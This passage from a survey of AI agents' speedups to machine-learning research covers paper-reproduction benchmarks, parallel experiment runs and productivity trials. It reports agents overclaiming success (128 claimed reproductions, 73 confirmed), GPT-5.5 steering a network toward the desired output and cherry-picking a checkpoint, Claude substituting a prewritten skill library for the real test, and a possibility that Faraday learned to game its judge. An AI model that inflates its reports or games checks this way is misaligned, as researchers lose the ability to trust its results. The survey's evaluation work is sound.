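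*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) selected 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, used whatever their authors had released, and fixed one target result for each before any agent started. The target came from the experiment that needed the least compute while supporting the paper's main claim. For one paper, the agent had to train a model that recognises satellite images and reach 79.42% accuracy, within a set tolerance. The agent had up to 96 hours per paper on an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU.

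Four agents each tried to reproduce every paper once. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the runs from their logs and outputs, and was told to treat the agent's own report as unverified. Three people divided the same runs among themselves and graded them without seeing Claude's grades. Their grades agreed fairly well with Claude's, with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Best agent | Results reproduced |
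|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Data only | Write the code, then train and test | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 of 33 (15%) |

Only the last row is reimplementation in the strict sense, and all four agents did worst on it. Together they reproduced 13 of 132 results, or 10%. Edward Raff succeeded with 64% of papers by hand, also without the authors' code, but he could spend months on a paper.

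These rates probably understate what a well-equipped researcher could get from an agent today. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini, which include the strongest models available, because of their cost. Nobody helped the agents or asked them to try again. The differences between agents are also uncertain because each agent attempted each paper only once.

Some of the failures may not be the agents' fault. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent carried out the right experiment but got a number outside the tolerance. Nobody had repeated these experiments by hand on the same computers, so Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't tell a bug from the effect of a different random seed or hardware. Fifteen of the 76 runs were reimplementations, and if all fifteen programs were correct, the success rate for reimplementation would rise from 10% to 21%.

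The most common mistake, made in 63 runs, was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 46, the agent ran the wrong experiment. In 38, it tested the wrong released file, such as a different version of the trained model. Stronger agents made this last mistake no less often. For seven papers, the released files listed a setting that contradicted the paper.

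Agents rarely ran out of computing time. Failed runs used only 29% of their budget on average, so most agents gave up or declared success with plenty left. In successful runs that involved rebuilding part of a method, the agent usually checked the new part against a figure in the paper before starting a compute-heavy experiment. Charles Low's film-search agent could have benefited from the same check when its accuracy jumped above 99%.

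The agents' own reports of success were unreliable. They claimed 128 reproductions, but the grader confirmed only 73, so at least 55 of the claims were wrong. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and the grader confirmed 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed only 19 and the grader confirmed 27. A researcher who trusted these reports would have accepted many wrong results from MiniMax and rejected some correct ones from DeepSeek.

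Failures also make each success more expensive. The average run cost $12.21, mostly for GPU time, but each confirmed reproduction cost $66.

### Good code for the wrong experiment

Falck and colleagues found that stronger models often failed at scientific judgement rather than engineering. They built 310 hour-long tasks from 100 well-known papers. In each task, a model must reproduce a figure without seeing the original. They then trained Faraday, a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters, to do these tasks. Faraday hands programming work to Codex running GPT-5.5, much as a researcher would.

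An automated judge scored how closely the new figure resembled the original, whether it supported the paper's claim, whether the experiment really tested that claim, how well the agent used its computing time and whether the agent acted honestly. Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and on 60% of tasks from scientific fields such as chemistry. Faraday was trained on the machine-learning tasks, so the 60% better indicates how it would do on a new paper. Its average lead on the scientific tasks was 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5.

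Faraday's lead over GPT-5.5 alone probably comes from better decisions about what to build and when to reject a result, rather than from better programming, since Faraday also used GPT-5.5 to write code. Falck and colleagues had Claude rewrite GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times, using feedback from earlier attempts, but this barely narrowed the gap.

They then read the attempts where Faraday's lead was largest. One task came from Voyager, a paper about an agent that learns skills by exploring a game world. The figure shows whether those skills help with crafting tasks the agent hasn't seen before. Claude's best attempt used a library of skills written in advance, which already included the ones needed to solve the tasks. The program ran and produced a figure, but it didn't test whether skills learned through exploration carry over to new tasks.

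Another figure shows a neural network that has learned to produce a regular on-off signal. When GPT-5.5's network failed to learn this, the agent used starting values and extra training goals to push it toward the right answer. It then picked a saved version that showed the desired result. In a chemistry task, a model was supposed to invent new molecules. GPT-5.5 simplified the method so much that its model couldn't generate any, and every molecule in its figure came from the dataset.

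Some of these attempts might pass a quick look at the figure. To catch the problem, a person has to know what the experiment was meant to test and read the code to see whether it did.

The examples are more convincing than the overall ranking. Faraday was trained on scores from the same kind of judge that ranked it, so it could have learned to produce attempts that such a judge scores highly. Experts also disagreed about which attempts were better. On a scale where 1 means two rankings are in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated, Falck and colleagues found that agreement averaged 0.30 between two human experts and 0.19 between the judge and a human. These tasks were especially contentious because the researchers had chosen those on which two versions of the judge disagreed most. In a separate comparison, experts preferred Faraday's attempt to both of its rivals' in 29 of 41 cases,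 but the judge had already put Faraday well ahead in all 41.

Every agent did worse on more recent papers, and papers about language models were among the hardest. Falck and colleagues suggest that models have seen less about recent papers in training, and that recent experiments are harder to shrink because they use more computing power. Success rates on older papers may therefore overstate how well agents can reproduce last month's work on language models.

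### Reproducing 2,226 papers in nineteen days

The ICML challenge is the largest of these efforts, but its results are the hardest to interpret. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), participants picked a paper, ran a coding agent on it and published a logbook of the experiments and results, claim by claim. The challenge ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Abid reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers.

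| Outcome for a paper | Share of the 2,226 papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 12% (266 papers) |
| At least one claim falsified or disputed | 23% |
| Teams reached conflicting results | 11% (242 papers) |

A paper can appear in more than one row. The 12% isn't a success rate for agents, because some papers lacked the data or code for a proper test, some participants only ran small experiments, and some of the papers were wrong. But several teams could work on the same paper, which gave it more than one chance.

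Hugging Face's (2026) challenge gave two points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim and one for a toy-scale reproduction. Participants could still get full marks if they replaced a paper's language model with an open one of similar quality, as long as the model wasn't the paper's own contribution and they documented the change. This made the challenge affordable, but it means a "full" reproduction may have used a different model from the original. The agent instructions in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* required agents to label toy experiments and explain why a larger one wasn't possible.

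The scoring also rewarded volume. The top two participants published 363 and 352 logbooks in 19 days. Reproducing 352 papers by hand, at 40 hours each, would take about seven years of full-time work, so counting finished logbooks would imply an enormous speedup.

Some of those logbooks, however, took very little work. *Falsification logbook* marks all six claims of a paper on reasoning in language models as false after recalculating figures from the paper's own tables. The paper reports a 45% drop in accuracy, for instance, but the recalculated drop is about 35%. This is a useful check for mistakes in arithmetic or wording, but it took a few seconds and didn't query any models. Reproducing the paper's experiments would take much more work.

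The conflicting results show how much a verdict depends on the choice of test. A commenter on a post by ProCreations, the second-place participant, went through the published verdicts and found 405 claims marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another. One was a mathematical claim about a range of values that included its endpoint, 2/3. ProCreations tested the claim at the endpoint and found that it failed. Another participant tested mostly values well inside the range, dismissed a miss near the endpoint as slow convergence, and counted the claim as verified.

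The same language model, GLM-5.2, judged both logbooks, and both verdicts fit the evidence it had. It graded only what each participant had tested, so its verdicts didn't settle whether the claim was true. Still, the endpoint test was clearly the better one here, because a single failure within the stated range disproves the claim.

The organisers rechecked every claimed falsification, because a bug in the agent's code can look like an error in the paper. Some of the claims were wrong, but others exposed real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness and code that optimised a different quantity from the one in its paper's theory. Several authors confirmed the problems and started correcting them.

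### What errors do to a speedup

The earlier example of an agent that fails half the time left out the work of spotting its failures. To include it, suppose a researcher needs *H* hours to reimplement a paper by hand. With an agent, the researcher spends *a* hours on prompts and *c* hours checking the result. The agent succeeds with probability *p*. If the checks catch every failure, and the researcher redoes each failed paper by hand, the average time per paper is *a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*H*. The speedup in attention time is then:

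speedup = *H* / (*a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*H*)

If a task takes 40 hours by hand or 2 hours of prompting, the speedup is 20x counting only the prompting. The next table adds the time for checks and failures. All the numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Agent's success rate | Speedup with 4 hours of checking | Speedup with 12 hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.0x | 0.8x |
| 60% | 1.8x | 1.3x |
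| 90% | 4.0x | 2.2x |
| 100% | 6.7x | 2.9x |

With 4 hours of checking, the agent breaks even at a success rate of 15%, because the 6 hours of prompting and checking are 15% of the 40 hours. The best rate for reimplementation in RECLAIM is also 15%, so an agent at that level would save no time on average. Stronger models and some help from the researcher should improve on that.

At lower success rates, failures limit the speedup more than prompting time does. If an agent succeeds on 60% of papers, the researcher still does the other 40% by hand, so the speedup can't exceed 2.5x even if prompting and checking take no time. At a 90% success rate, the maximum is 10x. Above 90%, checking time becomes the main limit.

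How long checking takes depends on what the researcher needs to know. OpenAI found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one PaperBench attempt by hand, and it assumed 12 hours when comparing the cost of human and automated grading. Each attempt had about 400 items to grade on average, so a researcher who only needs one baseline number to be right can check much less. Automated grading is cheaper than grading by hand, at about $66 per PaperBench attempt, but automated graders also make mistakes.

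The formula may overstate the time lost to failures, because a researcher can ask the agent to try again before doing the work by hand. Suppose the first attempt succeeds 60% of the time and each attempt takes the same 6 hours of attention. If a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, the speedup rises from 1.8x to 2.7x. But if the first attempt failed because the paper omits a crucial setting, the second may fail for the same reason. If it always does, the speedup falls to 1.6x. Failed attempts can also leave behind usable code, which would shorten the work by hand if the researcher can find what is wrong with it, though Low couldn't.

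The assumption that checks catch every failure is too optimistic. If they catch only half, an agent with a 60% success rate appears to give a speedup of 2.9x instead of 1.8x, because the researcher redoes fewer papers. But one paper in five then has a wrong result that nobody has noticed. With no checks, the speedup is the full 20x and two papers in five are wrong. If researchers report only hours, those who check less carefully will therefore look faster.

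## Running many experiments at once

A reimplementation is finished when its results match the paper's, but most other empirical work in machine learning is more open-ended. A researcher runs the same training program dozens or hundreds of times with small changes and looks for the changes that help. Agents can do this overnight and on many computers, so people often credit them with large speedups from "parallel" work.

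Running experiments in parallel can mean three things. One agent can launch many training runs at the same time, which takes more GPUs. Several agents can share one project, which requires different ideas for them to work on. Or one person can move between agents that each have a separate project, which takes more of that person's attention. Because the requirements differ, a speedup from one arrangement is a poor guide to the others.

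### Autoresearch on one GPU and on sixteen

The best-known example of one agent running many experiments is autoresearch, a small public program by the machine-learning researcher Andrej Karpathy. The agent tries to improve a small language model and may edit only the file that contains the model and its training loop. A second file prepares the data and scores the model, and a third holds written instructions.

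The agent edits the training file, trains the model for five minutes and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score improved, discards it if not, and starts again. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't trained on, so lower is better. Because every run lasts five minutes, results are comparable if they come from the same kind of GPU.

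An agent using one GPU can run about ten experiments an hour, including setup and the agent's thinking time. SkyPilot, which makes an open-source tool for running jobs on cloud computers, gave Claude Code 16 GPUs. In about eight hours, the agent submitted roughly 910 experiments and got valid results from about 700, or around 90 an hour.

| What the agent was changing | Experiments so far | Best score | Gain |
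|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 1.003 | |
| Training settings | about 200 | 0.981 | 0.022 |
| Width of the model | about 420 | 0.977 | 0.004 |
| Settings for the wider model | about 560 | 0.975 | 0.002 |
| Optimizer settings | about 700 | 0.974 | 0.001 |
| Combinations of settings | about 910 | 0.974 | Almost none |

With 16 GPUs, the agent also searched differently. It could test 10 to 13 variants in one five-minute round, including combinations of settings that might only help together. It tried six model widths at once, which would have taken half an hour on one GPU, then saw the trend and picked the best. SkyPilot suggests that an agent with one GPU might have tried a single width, seen no improvement and moved on.

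### Where the 9x comes from

SkyPilot reports that the 16 GPUs reached the same best score nine times faster than a simulated one-GPU search, in about 8 hours instead of 72. At ten experiments an hour, one GPU would take 70 hours to run 700 experiments, so the simulation seems to assume that an agent with one GPU would need about as many experiments as one with 16.

An agent with one GPU might need fewer experiments, because it sees each result before choosing the next experiment, while an agent with 16 GPUs has to choose a whole wave in advance. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) reports that Karpathy's own agent reached about 0.978 in fewer than 100 experiments on a single H100. That takes at most ten hours. SkyPilot's agent passed the same score somewhere between its 200th and 420th experiment, after roughly two to five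 hours. By that comparison, the speedup from 16 GPUs is no more than 2x to 5x. This is a rough check, since the two runs may have started from different versions of the code, but it shows how much the 9x figure depends on the simulated baseline.

Even if the 9x speedup is right, it applies only to elapsed time. The run used 128 GPU-hours (16 GPUs for 8 hours) to do what would have taken one GPU 72 hours. Valid training runs used only about 58 of those GPU-hours, and the rest presumably went to crashes, setup and waiting. The extra GPUs didn't free up the researcher's attention either, since an agent with one GPU also works unsupervised. SkyPilot puts the total cost at under $300, so the run could still be worthwhile for a team in a hurry.

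The late gains are also hard to separate from the hardware. Thirteen of the GPUs were H100s and three were H200s, a faster chip that fits about 9% more training steps into five minutes. The agent found that identical settings scored about 0.005 better on an H200, which is more than it gained in any phase after the first. The score of 0.975 came from an H200, so if the previous score of 0.977 came from an H100, the change of chip could explain the whole improvement. The agent noticed the difference between the chips without being prompted, and began screening ideas on the H100s and retesting the best ones on the H200s.

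SkyPilot's post is also an advertisement for the company's tool. It ends with instructions for repeating the run with that tool, and the company has no reason to look for a stronger baseline.

Without an agent, few researchers would start 700 training runs by hand. They would use a tuner, a program that picks the next settings to try from the results so far, which makes a tuner the stronger baseline. Ferreira and colleagues ran several tuners and agents three times each on the autoresearch task, with one GPU and 24 hours of training time per run. Claude Opus 4.6, which was free to edit the code, reached an average score of 0.9770 (lower is better). TPE, a tuning method published in 2011, reached 0.9768 by adjusting 14 settings. The two methods effectively tied, since their standard deviations were 0.0027 and 0.0019. The best average, 0.9739, came from combining Opus 4.6 with another classical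 tuner.

Stronger models have come out since, and an agent still saves some work compared with a tuner. Ferreira and colleagues had to choose a sensible range for each setting themselves, and a tuner can't rewrite the model. But for plain tuning, an agent saves only the hour or so it takes to set up a tuner, because the tuner already saves the weeks it would take to launch every run by hand.

### Picking the best of many results

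Running more experiments also makes it more likely that one will score well by luck. If 700 variants perform equally well but their scores vary a little at random, the best score will still look like an improvement.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures how large this effect can be. In one experiment, a program repeatedly rewrote the instructions for a language model that sorts short texts into categories, and kept the version with the best score. When it scored each version on only 16 examples, the winner appeared to gain 25 percentage points on both tasks. On fresh examples, the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 examples per score, the apparent gains fell to 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9.

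Autoresearch's scores are probably much less noisy than those from a 16-question test, but its agent reuses the same validation text for every experiment. Retesting the winning experiments on new text, with several random seeds, would show how much of the improvement is real.

SkyPilot ran into noise in a later project, in which Claude Code used four cloud machines to speed up llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. The agent ran more than 30 experiments in about three hours and kept five changes. A bug made its test script report 14 tokens per second instead of 52, and several experiments used the wrong baseline before anyone noticed. The machines also varied by up to 30% between runs, and one apparent gain of 2.1% vanished when the agent remeasured the baseline. SkyPilot's main result is a 15% increase in text generation speed, from 41.4 to 47.6 tokens per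 second. The baseline has a margin of ±19.2, about three times the size of the gain, and SkyPilot warns readers not to trust the exact percentages.

### What the extra experiments find

*Autoresearch on an Old Research Idea* describes a researcher who set Claude Code to work on eCLIP, their old project for matching images with text. The agent had one GPU, and each training run took about three minutes. The score was the average rank of the correct match in a list of search results, so lower is better. Over 42 experiments, which took one day according to daily.dev, the average rank fell from 344.68 to 157.43. The agent kept 13 changes and reverted 29.

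The largest gain came from fixing a bug that capped the model's temperature parameter at too low a value. Raising the cap improved the rank by 113 places, or 60% of the total gain. Tuning the settings added about 30 more. Changes to the model's attention mechanism didn't work, and neither did the more ambitious ideas the agent tried at the end.

The count of 42 experiments in a day overstates the progress, because most of the value came from one correction, which a careful colleague might have made by reading the code. But no one had made it before the agent did, and a person is less likely to spend a day on an abandoned project.

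The NanoGPT speedrun offers a better comparison with people because it has a public history of human records. METR counted 77 records up to March 2026 and found that four credited an AI agent alongside a human. Companies had built all four agents specifically for this kind of research. METR judged the agents' ideas to be shallow or moderately deep, and either imported or adapted from earlier work, but the same was true of many recent human records. One of the agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

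The records don't show how many attempts failed, how much computing the agents used or how closely people directed them. An experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect supplies some of this information. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Codex and Claude Code competed for two weeks in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents could change only the optimizer (the rule for updating the model's parameters), the training schedules, the starting values and a few other settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment* gives the best public record at the start as 3,225 steps. Claude Code reached 2,930 and Codex 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

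The agents used about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of running 42 GPUs day and night for about two weeks. No one recorded how many hours or GPUs the human contestants used, so we can't calculate a speedup. In the talk *the era of (auto) research* (2026), Bakouch said that Codex almost never stopped, but Claude Code stopped every nine or ten hours and declared the record unbeatable, which left it idle for about a third of the time.

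Newer models have done better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* ranks 18 models on the optimizer contest. Claude Fable 5 came first with 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap between a baseline of 3,290 steps and the human record, which by then was 2,600. It reached 3,010 steps on the first day, then took almost eight more days to improve by about the same amount again.

Agents do better on tasks that reward tuning. *NanoGPT-Bench*, a test by Intology, found that Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch recovered only 9.3% of human progress. The agents spent most of their computing power on tuning and rarely tried new algorithms. Intology makes a competing research agent, so it stands to benefit from this result, but the eCLIP agent behaved similarly.

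In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, an interpretability researcher, who studies what happens inside neural networks, describes a counterexample. Claude was working on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into simpler parts. Without being prompted, it found two relevant papers online, adapted their methods and tested them. The researcher hadn't heard of one of the methods, though an expert in both fields would probably have thought of it.

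### Several agents on one project

A second agent on the same project helps only if it tries something the first would not have tried. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent example, a system for improving language models. Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight GPUs, spent 104 hours training a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to follow instructions, reason and write code. The agents could read each other's notes and build on each other's models, but received no research advice from people.

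The model's average score on six tests rose from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the version Qwen's developer trained for the same purposes. It also scored slightly higher than that version on a second set of tests that the agents didn't know about. The project cost about $12,000.

Every new best model after hour 21 combined training by several agents, so sharing clearly mattered. But all four agents settled on the same public dataset within the first hour, and the few alternatives they tried later scored worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute the agents' shared choice to their being copies of one model that start with the same assumptions. They compare the team with the developer's model, not with a single agent using all 32 GPUs, so their result doesn't show how much time the other three agents saved.

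One remedy is to give each agent a different starting point. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes a project in which nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents each received their own deliberately vague one-line research direction. The agents communicated only by posting on a shared forum.

Another approach is to give the agents different roles. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares ways of organising agents that write GPU kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic. Agents with specialised roles and shared results produced kernels that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those from agents working independently. Sharing results without specialised roles was 1.3% to 33.9% worse than combining the two. These figures measure how fast the kernels run, not how long the agents took to write them, but they suggest that the benefit of coordination varies widely from task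 to task.

### How well agents manage parallel jobs

Agents from 2025 were bad at running several experiments at once. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five recent papers, removed each paper's new method from its code and asked agents to find a method that beat the older ones. An agent running GPT-5 completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. With a tool for launching training runs in the background and checking on them later, it completed only 11.2%.

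In one attempt, the agent launched three jobs, found their logs empty, and assumed the jobs had failed. It cancelled all three after 52 minutes. Other agents made the opposite mistake. After one log stopped changing, Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, checked it at least six times over eight hours. It noted that the timestamp was stuck, decided that the output was probably delayed, and kept waiting for a job that had crashed.

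The comparison has weaknesses. Each agent had a single GPU, so parallel jobs could save little time even if the agent managed them perfectly. The results also varied enormously between attempts at the same task.

Newer models have mostly stopped losing track of their jobs, but they still waste a lot of computing time. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on nine research tasks. Each task came with four or eight simulated GPUs that replayed recorded training runs, so an eight-hour job still took eight hours and returned real results. Only 52% of the GPU time went to work the answer required. Another 22% went to unnecessary work, and the GPUs were idle for the remaining 26%.

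In one task, Opus 5.5 had to decide which of nine optimizers to adopt. A new optimizer had to be fast enough and beat the current one by a set margin. Eight of the nine failed within the first half hour of training, so a careful engineer would have stopped them then and finished in 4.0 hours. Opus 5.5 ran all 50 available training runs to the end and reached the correct answer in 19.0 hours.

Opus took almost five times as long as the careful engineer would have to reach the same decision, even though it did very well on GPU use, the usual measure of efficiency. It kept the GPUs busy for 93% of that time. It also completed more experiments, with 50 finished runs, while the engineer would have started only 18 and finished 10.

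Simple instructions didn't help. When Pakhomov and colleagues told two of the models to keep every GPU busy, idle time fell but unnecessary work rose from 21% to 26%. A job scheduler had a similar effect. They succeeded by having the agent first write a plan that listed what each job was for and which early results would make other jobs pointless. A program then started and stopped the jobs and called on the agent only to make judgements. This removed 82% of the excess time across five models, although they had tuned the program on the same nine tasks they tested it on.

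These figures exaggerate the problem for ordinary research. Pakhomov and colleagues designed 28 realistic tasks and kept only the nine on which models reliably wasted time, even with the simple fixes. They dropped twelve because the models wasted too little time on them. They also point out that in the Athanor project, where separate software ran the jobs, GPUs spent less than 1% of the time waiting for an agent. The agents' remaining weakness is deciding which experiments to run and when to stop, which extra hardware does not fix.

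### How many agents one person can keep busy

When one person supervises agents on several projects, attention sets the limit. Suppose each agent works alone for *r* minutes and then needs *h* minutes of the person's time, to read its results and tell it what to do next. A full cycle takes *r* + *h* minutes. While the first agent works alone, the person has *r* minutes for the others, each of which needs *h*. That is enough for *r*/*h* more agents, so:

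largest useful number of agents = 1 + *r*/*h*

If an agent works for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, one person can keep six agents busy. At any moment, five are working and the person is dealing with the sixth. A seventh agent would add nothing, because six already take up the person's whole hour, and every agent would wait longer for its turn.

The same formula appears in research on robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich call the result "fan-out", the number of robots that one person can operate effectively. They calculate it from how long a robot can safely go without attention and how much effort each interaction takes.

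To turn this into a speedup, suppose each cycle produces something that would have taken the person 30 minutes by hand. The last column adds 5 minutes to each check for remembering what that agent was doing.

| Agents | Results per hour | Speedup | Speedup with 5 extra minutes per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1x | 1x |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5x | 0.5x |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5x | 1.4x |
| 6 | 6 | 3x | 2x |
| 7 | 6 | 3x | 2x |

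Compared with working by hand, a person gets half as much done by starting one agent and waiting for it, but three times as much by running six at once. A trial that timed tasks one after another would show only the slowdown.

The maximum speedup is the time the work takes by hand divided by the attention it takes with an agent, which here is 30 minutes / 10 minutes, or 3x. Running more agents helps a person reach that maximum but can't raise it. Using agents that work alone for longer doesn't necessarily raise it either. If each agent works alone for 100 minutes instead of 50, one person can supervise 11 agents but can still do only six checks an hour. Output increases only if the longer sessions produce more work worth checking. Halving the time each check takes doubles the maximum.

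The real limit can be higher or lower than the formula suggests. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that when working times and checking times vary, the largest useful team is never smaller than fan-out and sometimes larger. If all six agents happen to be working, the person can spend the spare minutes on a seventh, but can still make at most six checks an hour.

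Olsen and Goodrich give two reasons why the limit may be lower in practice. There may not be enough separate work for every robot, and each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the person has to keep more in mind. Programmers have the same problem. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports on 14 developers who regularly ran several coding sessions at once and already found it a burden to coordinate and monitor them and to recover the context after an interruption. METR used transcripts of people's sessions to estimate how many agents they actually keep working.

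### A forecast of 3–5x, cut to 1.5–2x

Agents help most when the experiments are quick and the results are easy to read. *My week using Claude Code* describes testing a new method on six benchmarks, with two possible architectures and two settings that strongly affected the results. Claude implemented the architectures and wrote a script to run all the combinations. The runs finished a few hours later, and Claude then wrote the analysis code, which the researcher thinks would have taken two hours to write by hand.

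Because follow-up questions took so little effort, the researcher asked more of them and analyzed the results more rigorously. Measures of time saved don't include this benefit. The researcher also had to specify exactly what to look for, such as a gap above 0.1 that lasted more than 50 training steps. A vaguer request would probably have led to a lot of back-and-forth, so each check would have needed more attention.

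*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a LessWrong post by another interpretability researcher, makes a forecast based on the same kind of work. It describes a project on parameter decomposition, which tries to break a neural network's parameters into simpler components. The team had spent most of its time repeating one loop. They trained toy models with many combinations of settings, studied the metrics and charts, and thought about what might be going wrong. Then they either ran more combinations or changed the training method.

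The team was testing more than 20 variations of the training objective and other details, so the number of combinations was huge. They also wanted to know how the settings affected each other, so finding one good combination wasn't enough. Very broad searches took too long to run and produced more output than anyone could read.

The researcher proposed having each agent in a large fleet run a few rounds of this loop. People would then review some of the results and decide what to explore next. Even a list of mediocre suggestions might help a strong researcher spot the underlying problem, so the agents didn't need good ideas of their own. The researcher expected that 6 to 12 months of work on tools, without better models, would make the project go 3 to 5 times faster than a year earlier. Tools from the previous month or two might already have made it 1.5 to 2 times faster. A 10x speedup would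 need models that could complete more rounds alone and offer better ideas.

Two months later, the researcher cut the project's forecast speedup to 1.5–2x. The tools and models had performed as well as expected, but the team had moved from toy models to real ones. Experiments that used to take less than an hour now took more than three, and the metrics were harder to interpret. The team also had to spend more of its effort thinking carefully about which variation to try. The researcher still expected a 3–5x speedup for the original kind of work, but had generalised too far from it.

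Neither figure is a measurement, but the reasons for the change fit the attention limit. Longer training runs let one person supervise more agents, if the team has enough GPUs and enough experiments that don't depend on each other's results. Unclear metrics are a bigger problem, because each check takes longer. If a check takes 30 minutes instead of 10, one person can do only two an hour, however many agents are waiting.

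A commenter on the post doubted even the original forecast. They agreed that researchers spend a ridiculous amount of time on menial work, but didn't think it was easy to automate. They had already set up their own experiments for fast feedback, and expected to gain more from better infrastructure and tuning methods than from agents. An agent has less time to save for a researcher who already gets results quickly.

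## Researchers' own estimates and randomised trials

The LessWrong researcher and the commenter who disagreed were both judging from experience, as are most people who report a speedup. METR tested this kind of judgement in early 2025 by timing programmers on tasks with and without AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but believed it had cut their time by 20%. Agents are much better now, and METR's second trial suggests they save time. It is unclear how much time they save, because many developers no longer want to work without them.

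### The early-2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

The tasks were real work, such as fixing bugs or adding features. Developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly allowed AI on 136 of the 246 tasks. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They typically recorded their screens and reported their own hours. These hours included time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for, so the standard for finishing a task was much stricter than getting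 the code to run.

By chance, the tasks done with AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. The raw averages differ by 34%, and adjusting for difficulty reduces this to 19%.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 1.64x |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 1.32x |
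| Developers' belief after the study | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84x |

The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI.

Becker and colleagues also labelled screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. Some said working with AI took less effort, which could explain why it felt faster, but the evidence for this was mixed.

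### What carries over to machine-learning research

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that AI could add little. The projects were also large and complex. The AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

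Several of these reasons apply less to a researcher who reimplements a paper. The program is new and fairly small, nobody has years of experience with it, and it doesn't have to meet the standards of a mature project. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Within the trial, AI slowed developers more on the tasks they knew best, which also suggests that familiarity matters, although the groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

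The trial also left out much of what takes time in research, such as choosing experiments and waiting for long training runs. Developers had to split any task of more than two hours into smaller ones, and the trial wasn't designed to measure what one person can do with several agents at once. The models are also several generations old now, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence of how fast a machine-learning researcher works today.

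The gap between felt and measured speed is more relevant, because researchers' self-reports rely on the same kind of judgement. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) describes a similar error outside programming. One group predicted how long tasks would take, and a second group of 1,001 people did them, either alone or with GPT-4o, while a hidden timer ran. People overestimated how much AI helped with simple tasks. Everyone assigned to use AI had to send it at least one message, however easy the task, so their times may be longer than in ordinary use. METR's developers could choose not to use AI on a task, but they still overestimated its benefits after weeks of experience.

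### The second trial and its missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Some of the projects were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no change.

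METR calls these results an unreliable signal of how much AI now helps, mainly because the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI were the most likely to be missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

| Problem in the second trial | Effect on the measured speedup |
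|---|---|
| Developers refused to work without AI | Too low |
| Participants held back tasks they wanted AI for | Too low |
| Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour | Too low, because more people refused or held back tasks |
| Some participants left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI | Probably too low |
| Participants had trouble logging hours while agents worked | Could be too low or too high |
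| The quality of the work differed with and without AI | Could be too low or too high |

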